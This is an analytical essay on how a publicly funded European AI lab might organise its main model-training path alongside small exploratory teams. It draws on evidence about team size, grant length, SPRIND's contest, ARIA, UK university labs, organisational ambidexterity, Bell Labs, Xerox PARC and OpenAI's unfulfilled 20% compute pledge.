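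OpenEuroLLM may have progressed more slowly because it had too many partners (20) or because it lacked computing time. Hajič said that creating a model within a large consortium was challenging, and credited the core partners in particular. But BLOOM had far more participants and finished a much larger model, though with less computation than Prelude took. OpenEuroLLM received its main allocation, more than 10 million GPU-hours on four machines (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), only in December 2025, about ten months after it started. In OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026), Hajič still named computing for the final models as a significant challenge.

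The number of partners looks less decisive when a fourth project, EuroLLM, is considered. Despite the similar name, EuroLLM is a separate European consortium, and it trained a 22-billion-parameter model on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. The University of Edinburgh lists itself, two other universities and two companies among the partners. In the Apertus team's own tests, a preview of the EuroLLM model averaged 53.0 on programming and mathematics, against 54.4 for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus.

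Four cases are too few to separate the effect of having many partners from the effects of money, computing, timing and goals. All four finished a model, which shows that a consortium can do so, but the comparison leaves out consortia that collapsed before training anything. None of the four reached the frontier, so they don't show that a consortium can get there.

For a lab owned by several countries, the cautious choice is to put the core team at one site, give it one machine for the main training run, and offer partners responsibility for languages, tests and tools. The partners' agreement should say that no partner is entitled to a component of the model.

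### Signs that the main path is in trouble

A director or an outside reviewer can check most of these signs in an afternoon, using the lab's experiment records and its agreement with the partners.

| Sign | What to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A partner holds a component as a right | Whether the component beat the alternative in a small-scale test | Replace it if it lost, and give the partner work with a clear boundary |
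| The freeze date passes and changes continue | How many late changes were not on the permitted list | Move them to the next run |
| The lab trains many models with no clear purpose | Whether each has a named user or answers a research question | Stop those that have neither |
| Managers outside the team hold up releases to get their own results in | Who asked for the delay, and what test result supported it | Let the technical head decide |
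| The team reports progress on one benchmark | Scores on tasks that nobody used during development | Add tests before approving a larger run |

One missed freeze date may only mean that the host delivered the processors late. If the lab misses two in a row while the processors are ready, the technical head probably lacks the authority to refuse changes, and the board should fix that before it pays for another run.

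## Setting up small exploratory teams

Exploratory teams can't work to the main path's schedule because they test unproven approaches and can't promise a finished design by a freeze date. A team's most useful result may be proof that its approach fails. Founders have to decide how large these teams should be, how many to fund and for how long, how freely they may change course, and who chooses and stops them.

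### Team size

Advocates of small teams usually cite *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), in which Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They scored each work by how later works cited it:

D = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

A paper's score is (A − B)/(A + B + C), where A is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its sources, and C is the number that cite its sources but not the paper. A score near 1 means that later researchers treated the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means that they treated it as an addition to earlier work. As teams grew from one person to 50, papers fell by 70 percentiles on this score, patents by 30 and software by 50. The decline remained when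 Wu and co-authors controlled for topic and individual authors.

Critics have since found faults in the score. A paper with a long reference list offers later authors more sources to cite, which raises B and C and lowers D whatever the paper's merit. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2025), by Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli, adjusted for such effects and found that the link with team size became very small, and reversed for teams of about eight or more. Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues (2024) showed that a paper whose references are missing from the database automatically gets the top score, because no later work can appear to cite both it and its sources. The score also covers only published work, so it leaves out small teams that produced nothing.

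This evidence is too weak to fix a team size, but the practical case for small teams is better. They are as easy to coordinate as the main path's core group, and a team of six costs much less to stop than a team of 60. But the University of Oxford reports that the leaders of BOLD, one of two new British university labs, have joined five research groups into one lab because they think AI research now needs bigger, more integrated teams with shared infrastructure. The two views are compatible if shared engineers look after the code, data and processors while each research team stays small. A reasonable starting size is four to eight people, including at least one who can run training on many processors.

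The 2024 plan for a European lab assumes €500,000 per employee per year, so a team of six would cost €3 million a year, excluding computing. Teams in the first stage of SPRIND's contest get up to €3 million for seven months. The full amount would pay five people at the same rate and leave enough to rent about 175 processors for all seven months.

### Number of teams

If each idea has a probability p of working, and the ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n teams succeeds is

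P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, three teams give a 27% chance of at least one success, and ten teams give 65%. Reaching 90% would take 22 teams. The chances are lower if all the teams share an assumption, for example that a certain kind of training data will be plentiful, because they would all fail if it proved wrong. SPRIND's ten teams are well diversified against this risk. According to SPRIND's *Ten teams selected for Stage 1 of Next Frontier AI* (2026), their subjects include robotics, live streams of sensor data, systems that keep learning after release, automated science, and models trained on the parameters of other models.

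The budget limits how many teams a lab can run. Ten teams of six would cost €30 million a year, more than a third of the €80 million a year in cash that the European Future AI Initiative might receive. Twenty-two teams would cost €66 million, which would leave almost nobody to build a main path. A lab with that budget should therefore start with about ten.

A public lab could explore more ideas at low cost by giving small grants to outsiders. Britain's research agency ARIA offers "seed" awards of up to £500,000 for ideas outside its main programmes. Ilan Gur, its chief executive at the time, told Eric Gilliam in *Inside ARIA, the UK's Bet to Build Scientific Revolutions* that applicants write three pages and hear back within three weeks. The lab could make a few such awards each year and hire the people whose results hold up.

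### Length of funding

The best-known evidence on funding length comes from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which compares two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds selected people for five years at a time, lets them change projects, reviews them leniently at first, and gives those it drops up to two years to wind down. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, pays for specified projects, reviews them more often, and is less tolerant of failure.

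Azoulay and co-authors compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, weighting the comparison group so that its earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists. The HHMI scientists then published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%. They also published 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before. We would expect more successes and more failures if the HHMI scientists were taking greater risks.

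However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it gave them more money and prestige as well as more time. The study therefore supports the combination but can't isolate the effect of grant length. In a later survey experiment, *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham presented American academics with hypothetical grants of varying length and size. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure, and the effects were small overall. This suggests that a three-year project will do little to encourage risk-taking by researchers whose jobs end with it.

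Experiments in AI are also faster than most in biology, since a team can test an idea on a small model in days. Five years without a serious review would be too long when the leading companies may reach the same result in one. A term of two to three years, with a decision after the first on whether to continue, is a sensible compromise. ARIA planned nearly these terms for part of its Safeguarded AI programme, with £14.2 million for three to six teams over 27 or 30 months and a decision after 12 months on whether each should continue.

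The one-year decision should depend on what the team has learned. A team that has clearly shown why its approach fails on small models has used the money well, and the lab can offer its members a new question. If a team's results are promising but inconclusive, it should run a harder experiment before the lab gives it more money.

### Freedom to change direction

HHMI's scientists could drop a project without asking anyone, and Gur wanted ARIA to do something similar at a larger scale. A programme might discover that 5% of its work had become valuable, spend ten times as much on that part and cut back the rest. A lab that holds teams to their original proposals can't do this, and teaches them to propose only what they already know will work.

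A team under pressure may turn to easier work that gives quick results, such as fine-tuning a model for one industry or compressing an existing one. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026) lists both among the projects it will not fund, along with copies of established models and plans that rely mainly on more computing power. A lab can adopt a similar list of exclusions and let teams change their method or question within those limits, provided they record why. If a team wants to pursue excluded work, that work should move to the main path or end.

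### Stopping a team

Stopping a team is harder than choosing one, because its members know most about its prospects and have most to lose. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), Florian Ederer and Gustavo Manso had people run a simulated lemonade stand. Participants experimented more when their pay forgave early failure and rewarded later success. The threat of early termination discouraged them from exploring, but a guaranteed payment on dismissal reduced this effect. Running a lemonade stand is very different from doing research, but the finding agrees with HHMI's practice of winding down support gradually. Six months' salary for a team of six would cost €1.5 million on the earlier assumption, which is a modest price for honest reports about the team's prospects.

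Someone outside the team must be able to make the decision alone, on a date that everyone knows in advance. Three current ways of choosing teams assign that power very differently.

| | Programme director (ARIA) | Contest (SPRIND) | University consortium (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | One director, with at least one outside reviewer | A jury of ten researchers, founders and executives | The state funder picks the lab, whose leaders pick the projects |
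| First award | Up to £500,000 for a seed project, more within a programme | Up to €3 million per team | About £8 million per lab |
| First decision on more money | After 12 months in the example above | After seven months | A review about six months into an 18-month grant |
| Who can stop the work | The director | The jury | The funder, at the review |

### Programme directors at DARPA and ARIA

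DARPA, the American defence research agency, usually appoints programme managers for three to five years. Each designs a programme around a technical goal, funds outside teams to reach it, and can drop those that fall behind. DARPA still asks proposers a list of questions from George Heilmeier, its director in the 1970s, including what "mid-term and final exams" will check for success. A public lab can ask every exploratory team to name such tests on the team's first day.

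ARIA borrowed much of this. Its directors usually serve three years and can serve two more, according to *Term-limited by design*. Each programme has about £50 million. Because so much depends on its director's judgement, ARIA puts a lot of effort into hiring. *How we found our new Programme Directors* describes more than 300 applicants for eight posts, interviews in which outside experts tested their technical knowledge, and a day on which finalists worked on each other's ideas.

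This arrangement's main advantage is that one convinced person can fund an idea that a committee would reject. Gur told Gilliam that a sharp split among experts was a good sign, because an idea that everybody likes will get money elsewhere and one that nobody likes is probably bad. There is some evidence that directors choose projects this way. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2017), by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, found that directors at ARPA-E, the American energy research agency, favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer rated them highly.

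ARIA also tested plans cheaply before making a large commitment. For its Safeguarded AI programme, it wanted a new non-profit organisation to develop AI with verifiable safety guarantees, which would have been a small public lab. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* offered £1 million in total to as many as five teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a full plan. The plans had to cover governance, security, finances and recruitment as well as research. One organisation would then receive £18 million, and teams without first-phase money could also apply.

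ARIA never made the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme director, David Dalrymple, explained that commercial models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities that the new organisation was meant to develop. He already expected to reject all the applicants, but had not thought of stopping the selection so close to the deadline until ARIA's technology chief suggested it. The chief executive agreed to this during a call.

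Few public funders could abandon £18 million of planned spending that quickly, and the decision was probably right given how fast commercial models went on to improve. But the three people who made it ran the programme and the agency, so nobody independent checked their forecast, and teams that had spent months on their plans lost the chance to win. The test of plans also could not have caught the problem, because a team can write an excellent plan for work that companies are about to do anyway. A public lab that uses such a test should also ask what the leading companies would have to do in the next two years to make the work unnecessary.

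Directors tend to miss ideas outside their own field or taste. The Good Science Project describes a similar weakness in Thomas Edison's laboratory, where the staff followed his attention from one subject to the next and would have had little to do without his ideas. Seed awards help, but the directors choose those too. Until 2026, new ARIA directors spent their first months defining an area to work in, but the next group will choose from seven that ARIA's *Opportunity spaces* announced in August. They will start faster, but an idea that fits none of the seven will be harder to fund.

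It is a warning sign if a director has stopped no team after two years, because either the teams were unusually good or the power to stop them is only nominal. Another is a set of projects that all depend on the director's own earlier research. When a director's term ends, a successor who has worked on the program from the start, as Nora Ammann had when Dalrymple handed her Safeguarded AI, is less likely to drop sound projects by accident but also less likely to question old assumptions.

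### SPRIND's contest

SPRIND's Next Frontier AI contest starts with many teams and gives more money to fewer of them at each stage. Before the contest opened, SPRIND ran a five-month round for early concepts. Staff made a first selection, and an outside jury made the final decision after a pitch. The main contest runs for 24 months. At the end of a stage, the jury can tell a team to go on, change direction or stop. The amounts below are maximums and exclude VAT.

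| Stage | Ends | Teams | Length | Per team | Total | Spent on teams that won't finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | 7 months | €3 million | €30 million | €21 million |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | 8 months | €8 million | €48 million | €24 million |
| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | 9 months | €15.5 million | €46.5 million | none |

The total is €124.5 million if every place is filled. The three finalists can receive €26.5 million each, or €79.5 million together. The remaining €45 million, about 36%, goes to the seven teams that drop out. SPRIND could have chosen three teams at the start and saved that money.

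The value of the €45 million depends on how well the jury can judge ideas. If each idea again has a 10% chance of being good, ten teams have a 65% chance of including at least one good idea, compared with 27% for three teams, but only three of the ten reach the end. If the jury eliminated teams by lottery, the chance of finishing with a good idea would still be 27%, so the extra money would not have improved that chance. If a good idea had a 70% chance of surviving both eliminations, the chance of finishing with one would rise to about 52%.

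Seven months should be enough to find out whether an idea works on a small model, but may be too short to show that its advantage survives at larger sizes. SPRIND's Stage 1 milestones reflect this. Teams should produce a technical report or preprint, and models or code that give some indication of how the approach will scale. Teams must confirm or disprove that it scales in Stage 2. In the first seven months, they must also show that they have efficient research processes and control over their spending, which may be a burden for a team of five.

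The €45 million also pays for seven young companies with trained staff, which may find other backers. But the public gets less of the knowledge than it would from a lab that employed the same people. Under SPRIND's rules, participants own their results, and the agency may use them only for its own purposes. If a company fails to exploit its results, SPRIND can make it license them to others on fair terms, but only for three years after the agreement ends. A funder could improve on this by holding back part of each payment until a departing team publishes an account of what it tried and why that failed.

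The contest tends to miss ideas that take a long time to develop and ideas with no business attached. Applicants had to be complete teams with a company by the time the money arrived, and the jury considers whether an approach can attract further funding. That criterion makes sense because the contest can't pay for a frontier lab alone. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* (2026) reported a prospect of up to €1 billion in follow-on funding for the winning labs, about eight times the contest's budget. But the criterion also steers public money towards ideas investors already like, which weakens the case for a public contest.

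The first evidence of whether the eliminations work will come in February 2027. SPRIND can advance "up to" six teams. If it advances six when only three have convincing results, the jury is ranking the teams without judging whether each deserves more money. Another warning sign would be a surviving team whose new plan is an ordinary language model with an unusual feature. According to SPRIND's *Your journey starts here*, the teams can see some of each other's work, so the agency could ask them to rerun each other's main experiments before each decision. The jury should know if a rival team can't reproduce a result.

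### The UK's university consortia

UKRI chose two university labs in June 2026. University College London leads SOFAIR, which works with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh on new model architectures, including some for widely available hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, which works with University College London and Imperial College London on new learning methods, robots, and AI that cooperates with people. According to UKRI, the labs will share up to £60 million, an average of up to £30 million each. The original plan was one lab with £40 million.

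That comes to about £5 million a year for each lab over six years, less than half of what a SPRIND finalist can receive each year for two years. But the universities already pay many of the senior researchers, and the British labs have much longer to show results. EPSRC's *Fundamental AI Research Lab (Grant)*, the original call from the research council that runs the programme, also offered two million GPU-hours a year, enough to run about 230 GPUs continuously. BOLD may also get up to £5 million of support from AMD, mainly computing, in the first 18 months, under a memorandum of understanding reported in ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*.

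Each lab starts with about £8 million, roughly matching the call, which offered up to £6 million for 18 months of research and £1.9 million for doctoral students over six years. The rest of the funding depends on a review that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. Under the call, labs submit a full proposal about six months after the start and an expert panel interviews them. The target for announcing the result is early February 2027. A successful lab would then get a five-year grant from May 2027.

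A review this early can't judge research, because BOLD held its launch event only in September and was still recruiting fellows then. The panel can examine the plan, the people and the partners, much as ARIA's three-month test would have done, but with a working lab instead of a proposal. The large commitment is therefore based on promises, and the call provides for further reviews only at about three and five years. A lab that lost direction in its second year could continue for some time before its funders intervened.

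Within that structure, BOLD will test many early ideas quickly and scale up the best, with 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students in its first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*. Doctoral students have about four years to follow an idea, and a fellow can pursue one without a business plan. This suits slow, open work that SPRIND's contest would reject, but it makes abrupt changes harder, because a lab can't easily cancel a student's thesis when a company publishes the same result.

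A consortium is likely to miss people and ideas outside its member groups. The call excluded applicants based solely in industry and required a considerable record of leading AI research, which favours established professors. An idea that interests none of them has no obvious sponsor. Reporting also takes time, with monthly meetings during set-up, updates every six months, annual reports and a quarterly advisory board. A central office can handle much of this work, and the lab should not pass it on to teams of six.

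A consortium is most likely to fail because its groups carry on as before under a shared name. BOLD's leaders have promised to merge their labs into one. Reviewers can check this by counting the projects with members from more than one university and seeing whether the groups share code. They can also ask which existing project each professor ended to make room for a new one. If no professor ended any, the money has probably made five groups larger without combining them into one lab.

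### Combining the three methods

A public lab with about ten exploratory teams can combine several ways of selecting and supporting them. Two or three directors with fixed terms could choose eight of the teams and keep the power to stop them. The lab could reserve the other two places for proposals that every director has turned down but one outside reviewer strongly supports, to include ideas that the directors' tastes would exclude. A contest is worth the overhead when an approach needs a company to develop it further, and a university partnership suits questions that may take a doctoral student a full four years.

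## Keeping the two kinds of team apart while ideas and people move between them

Even well-chosen exploratory teams need protection when the lab gets busy. In the weeks before a large training run, the main path can always use more processors and engineers, and taking them from an exploratory team causes no delay that a minister would notice. If the director does this before every run, the exploratory teams will end up abandoning their experiments. Isolating the teams completely is no better, because the main path then never uses what the exploratory teams find.

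### Why quick returns crowd out exploration

The organisation theorist James March gave the standard account of this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). He called the search for new possibilities "exploration" and the refinement of what already works "exploitation". Returns from exploration are less certain, take longer, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that did the work. An organisation that learns from its results will therefore learn mostly from exploitation.

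In an AI lab, a better data mix can raise the next model's score within weeks, so the people who found it get more processors and become better at finding such improvements. A new learning method may need two years to match the lab's current model, which keeps improving in the meantime. Exploration can disappear this way even if each decision is sensible. March called the process effective in the short run but "self-destructive in the long run". Exploring new methods without improving existing ones also fails, because the organisation collects undeveloped ideas and never becomes especially good at anything.

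March's simulation gives another reason for separation, even when nobody is fighting over resources. It had 50 people, 30 true-or-false questions about the world, and an official view of the answers. People gradually adopted the official view, while the official view shifted towards the beliefs of people whose answers were more accurate. Everyone eventually agreed, whether or not they were right. The organisation learned most when the official view changed quickly but people adopted it slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners produced most of the gains from variety, but the fast learners benefited from them, so nobody had a personal reason to learn slowly.

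An exploratory researcher who attends every main-path meeting may similarly adopt that team's assumptions before testing an alternative. The effect is probably weaker in a real lab, because AI researchers can run experiments, whereas March's simulated people never checked their beliefs against reality. A later simulation, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, divided an organisation into partly isolated groups. A moderate number of links between groups worked best, because good ideas could spread without making everyone think alike too soon. This held when the modellers varied the difficulty of the problem, staff turnover and how quickly the environment changed.

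### Separate units joined at the top

Management researchers Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman proposed putting exploratory work in a separate unit with its own staff, methods and culture, and making its head part of the organisation's senior team. This became standard advice. Their paper *The Ambidextrous Organization* (2004) compared 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries.

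| How the company organised the attempt | Attempts | Share that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| A cross-functional team outside the management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| An independent unit without support from the hierarchy | 4 | None |
| A separate unit joined to the rest through senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

The newspaper *USA Today* tried two of these designs. In 1995 its publisher, Tom Curley, set up an online news service on a different floor, staffed it with outsiders and let it run independently. Print executives treated it as a competitor and shared little with it. It ran short of cash and lost talented people. In 2000 Curley kept the unit separate but appointed a new head who supported sharing news across print, web and television. The heads of the three units met daily, and executives' bonuses depended on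 growth in all three. The website became profitable enough to help the company through the internet crash.

This evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because the sample is small and the researchers who favoured the design also judged which projects had succeeded. Comparing the same project before and after a change is more convincing, and seven of the eight projects that moved to the recommended design improved substantially. But companies often change other things at the same time. Curley, for example, also changed the leader, the strategy and the bonuses.

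A survey of 230 firms, reported in *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity* (Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues, 2009), supports the part about links. Firms with more separate units did more of both kinds of innovation, with a standardised coefficient of 0.23. Adding measures of how the units were connected reduced the coefficient to 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Cohesion within the senior team and formal links such as liaison staff and joint projects both mattered, but shared bonuses, which were prominent in the *USA Today* story, had no significant effect. The data came mostly from executives describing their own firms, so the survey can't prove that the links caused the innovation.

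Larger reviews give mixed evidence on how much this matters. *Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations and found that separation helped firms of all sizes balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high technology. But *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019) cites a 2013 meta-analysis, *Organizational ambidexterity and performance*, that found a correlation of only 0.06 between this balance and a firm's performance, which would explain less than half a percent of the variation in performance between firms. The meta-analysis found stronger effects when managers judged performance themselves, which is a reason to distrust studies that report larger benefits.

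Both results can be true, because separation can help an organisation do both kinds of work without making it more profitable. The first result matters more to a public lab, since its founders want both a working model and new methods. They should still treat separation as a sensible default, without expecting the success rates in the 2004 article.

### Four arrangements

Separate units under one director are only one way to organise the work.

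| Arrangement | Main cost | Typical failure | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same people divide their time | Constant switching slows both kinds of work | Exploration stops before each deadline and does not restart | A staff of a few dozen, with ideas that take days to test |
| Separate units under one director | Extra managers, and people whose job is to connect the units | The director favours the unit with the nearest deadline | Enough staff for a full main path and several exploratory teams |
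| Separate organisations | Duplicated administration, software and contracts | Nobody on the main path takes up the results | Ideas that are years from use, or experts who won't change employer |
| Alternating periods | Weeks lost in restarting each kind of work | A late training run uses up the exploratory period | A small staff that gets a large block of processors only now and then |

The case for letting the same people do both kinds of work rests on *Contextual Determinants of Organizational Ambidexterity* (Gibson and Birkinshaw, 2002), which used data from 4,234 people in 41 business units. Units whose leaders combined ambitious goals and discipline with support and trust were better at being efficient and adaptable at the same time, and they performed better. Doing both would suit researchers who do small experiments, but an engineer responsible for a pretraining run can't leave it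 one day a week to pursue something else.

Hill (2023), in *Organizational Ambidexterity*, credits Robert Duncan with proposing in 1976 that organisations alternate between a loose structure for starting innovations and a stricter one for carrying them out. Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the Wind*, re-examined well-known company cases and suggested that alternating may give better long-run performance than doing both at once, and that separating teams adds some benefit within each longer period. The evidence is only a handful of cases. An AI lab that stopped its main line of work for a year would also lose engineers to companies that kept going.

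Separate units can waste money too. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Building Ambidexterity Into an Organization* cites as a warning the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, whose research centres duplicated each other's work. It also notes that Hewlett-Packard, 3M and Intel combined separate units with time for individuals to explore.

A lab of about 160 people, which the European initiative's cash might support, can staff ten exploratory teams of six and a separate main path. It should put both under one director and give main-path researchers four to six weeks after each large run to try their own ideas. Long-term work should stay within the research organisation but outside the modelling team, which, according to Interconnects, plans only one or two models ahead. Separate organisations are best kept for small grants to outsiders.

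### Bell Labs and Xerox PARC

The history of Bell Labs shows how much the use of an idea depends on the people who receive it. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system. Its researchers invented the transistor in December 1947, and AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, was producing transistors by 1951. Bell Labs had a separate group of systems engineers, who studied what the telephone network needed and which research could supply it. It also placed development engineers in laboratories inside Western Electric's factories.

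Jack Morton, who led the transistor's development, later described a rule that two groups should have one barrier and one bond between them. Groups with different managers should share a building, and groups in different places should share a manager. A lab spread across several countries could easily break this rule by giving a distant partner institute its own management.

Xerox, the photocopier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970. By 1973 researchers there had built the Alto, a personal computer with a graphical screen and a mouse, and were developing the Ethernet network to connect such machines. Xerox did not release a commercial computer based on this work until 1981. It cost about $16,000 and sold poorly. Apple staff visited PARC in 1979, and Apple later used similar ideas in the Macintosh. Several PARC researchers left and built successful companies, including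 Adobe.

Xerox made billions of dollars from the laser printer, which was invented at PARC, although PARC is often described as a complete failure of technology transfer. The printer used a copier's machinery, and Xerox already had engineers who could make it and salespeople who could sell it. PARC's personal computer needed a business that Xerox did not have, and Xerox's product divisions had other plans. Bell Labs had the advantage of a parent company with a monopoly, which could use the lab's inventions without worrying much about competitors.

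In a public lab, an idea that fits the existing model, such as a better way to filter data, will usually reach the main path without special help. If an idea needs new software or a new training method, the lab should make receiving it part of a named main-path engineer's job. It should appoint that engineer before the idea is finished, while the exploratory team can still adjust its work to what the engineer needs.

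### The two-track plan for a European lab

In its 2025 blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations proposed running two kinds of programme side by side. In ARPA-style programmes, like those at DARPA and ARIA, a director funds outside teams. The other kind follows the model of the focused research organisation (FRO), a time-limited, in-house team built to solve one defined technical problem. The Lean FRO, for example, began in 2023 with a five-year plan to improve Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

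Under the plan, a new programme director would spend three months refining a proposal with a panel of independent experts. The lab's leaders would then decide whether to approve the programme, how much security it needs and which track it belongs on. The programme would last five to seven years, compared with the two to three years suggested earlier for exploratory teams. Work with dangerous uses, such as AI for finding software flaws, would almost always stay in-house, as would work that needs one team to stay together, such as training a large model. The outside programmes would let several countries host research without dividing up the central team. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* recommended the same combination of a central team and outside programmes for the Commission's RAISE scheme.

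The two tracks are not the same as exploratory work and the main path, because either kind of work can belong on either track.

| | Outside partners | In-house team |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory work | A university group tests a new learning method | A small team studies a method that attackers could misuse |
| Main-path work | Partners collect language data and write tests | The core team pretrains the model |

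A lab could therefore adopt both tracks and still let a large in-house training project take all the resources from the small in-house teams. The plan protects long-term work with a separate rule that reserves at least 25% of both computing and staff spending for "foundational" programmes, because the Centre feared that resources would otherwise drift towards quick wins. The figure is only an equal share among the plan's four areas (foundational work, scaling, applications and hardware), and the Centre chose it to show that foundational work matters at least as much as the others.

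A lab should define the reserved part by who controls it, as resources that the main path's technical head can't direct. The Centre's foundational programmes include research into what happens inside models, architectures with mathematical guarantees, and more reliable reasoning. If the reserved part were defined by topics like these, a cheaper training method might not qualify, while a large study of the lab's current model might, even if it mainly helped the main path.

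The plan's systems engineers take their name from Bell Labs. They would follow the whole portfolio, look for uses outside the lab, and help programmes that are waiting for each other. The Centre gives the example of a new algorithm that needs a new kind of chip, which nobody will design until the algorithm has been shown to work. The same thing happens inside a lab when an exploratory team can't test its idea at scale without better software, and main-path engineers won't write software for an unproven idea. A systems engineer with some time and processors of their own could write a rough version of the software.

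According to the blueprint, DARPA spent 7–9% of its research and development budget on such people in 2017. The same share of an €80 million annual cash budget would pay for 11 to 14 people. That is probably too many for a lab whose teams mostly share one site, but three or four would be reasonable. They would become administrators if they spent most of their time preparing reports for partner governments.

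### What happened to OpenAI's promise of 20%

A protected share is a part of the budget or computing power that managers may not move to the main path. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023, when it committed 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team. The team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people.

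Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other research groups, with John Schulman in charge. Leike joined Anthropic in May, and Schulman followed in August.

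That summer, after US senators asked about the promise, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original promise was for long-term research, but this one can also cover testing a product before release, which OpenAI would have to do anyway.

Some of the evidence comes from people who had left unhappy, and OpenAI published no figures that would settle the matter. But the wording would have caused trouble even if both sides had acted in good faith. The 20% could have meant a fifth of the machines OpenAI had in July 2023, or a fixed amount of computing to spend over four years. In the first case, if the company's computing power tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen to about 7% after one year and 2% after two.

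A public lab can avoid this by stating its protected share in GPU-hours per quarter and naming the machines. For a lab with 100 million GPU-hours a year, a 25% share is 6.25 million a quarter. If the total grows, the protected hours should grow in proportion. The agreement should name the people who may use the hours, and only the board should be able to reduce them, by a published vote. Every month the lab should publish how many hours the exploratory teams requested, received and used. A growing gap between hours requested and hours received is the earliest sign that the teams are not getting their protected share.

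A director also has little reason to take processors in another country, because they can't easily join the main training run. A lab that receives hours on several public machines should keep its largest block for the main path and put much of the protected share elsewhere, after adjusting for older or slower chips.

The European Future AI Initiative still has time to write such rules. Libnanews reports that the initiative's lab will divide computing time among the projects it chooses, and that an advisory committee of researchers and entrepreneurs will help write the rules for allocating public resources.

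### A promotion ladder for 25 million GPU-hours

The exploratory teams must also divide the 25 million hours left over from the main path. A promotion ladder gives many ideas a little computing power and a few ideas much more, whereas an equal split of 2.5 million hours for each of ten teams would give a failing idea as much as a brilliant one. Between rungs is a promotion gate, a scheduled decision based on preset criteria about whether an idea gets more resources or stops.

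| Rung | Ideas | GPU-hours per idea | Total GPU-hours | What one idea can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50,000 | 5 million | About ten three-day experiments on 64 processors |
| 2 | 20 | 250,000 | 5 million | Use 256 processors for about 40 days |
| 3 | 5 | 2 million | 10 million | Use 1,024 processors for about 80 days |
| Reserve | – | – | 5 million | Repeat doubtful results or support a late idea |

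An idea should pass the first gate only if it beats a well-tuned standard method using the same compute, and the second only if the advantage holds in models several times larger. An idea on the third rung gets more compute hours than BLOOM's final training run used, so it should produce a result that researchers on the main path can't dismiss as a toy experiment.

Each of ten teams would need to test ten ideas a year, or about one every five weeks. This is possible only if they share code and data and can start a small experiment without applying first. The gates apply to ideas, so a team whose idea fails can start another the next day. SPRIND's contest eliminates whole companies, which makes each decision more consequential, and SPRIND does most of its selecting before the contest starts. It expected several hundred to several thousand applications, according to Calea Europeană's *Germania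 lansează o competiție de 125 milioane de euro*.

The number of proven ideas that a ladder produces is roughly

N = G·s·t

where G is the number of good ideas at the start, s is the share of them that pass the first gate, and t is the share of those that pass the second. Suppose 10 of the 100 ideas are good. If the first gate lets through 80% of the good ones and the second gate lets through half of the rest, the lab ends the year with four proven ideas among the five on the third rung.

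#### Stricter gates

If the lab promotes only ten ideas at the first gate and two at the second, it uses 11.5 million hours on the three rungs instead of 20 million. The reserve grows to 13.5 million hours, more than twice what the main Apertus run took. But the lab finishes with at most two proven ideas. Strict gates therefore suit a lab that already has a strong candidate to replace its main path and needs to test it at full size. A new lab should start with looser gates because it doesn't yet know which of its researchers' hunches to trust.

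#### Misleading small experiments

The first rung is useful only if small experiments predict larger ones. If they don't, the first gate would in effect choose ideas at random. The 20 ideas on the second rung would then include two good ones, and the lab would end the year with one proven idea instead of four. It would do better to skip the first rung and spend the same 10 million hours testing 40 ideas at 250,000 hours each. Those 40 would include four good ones, and two would pass the second gate. On these assumptions, the first rung is worth having only if its gate lets through more than 40% of the good ideas, twice the share that would pass at random.

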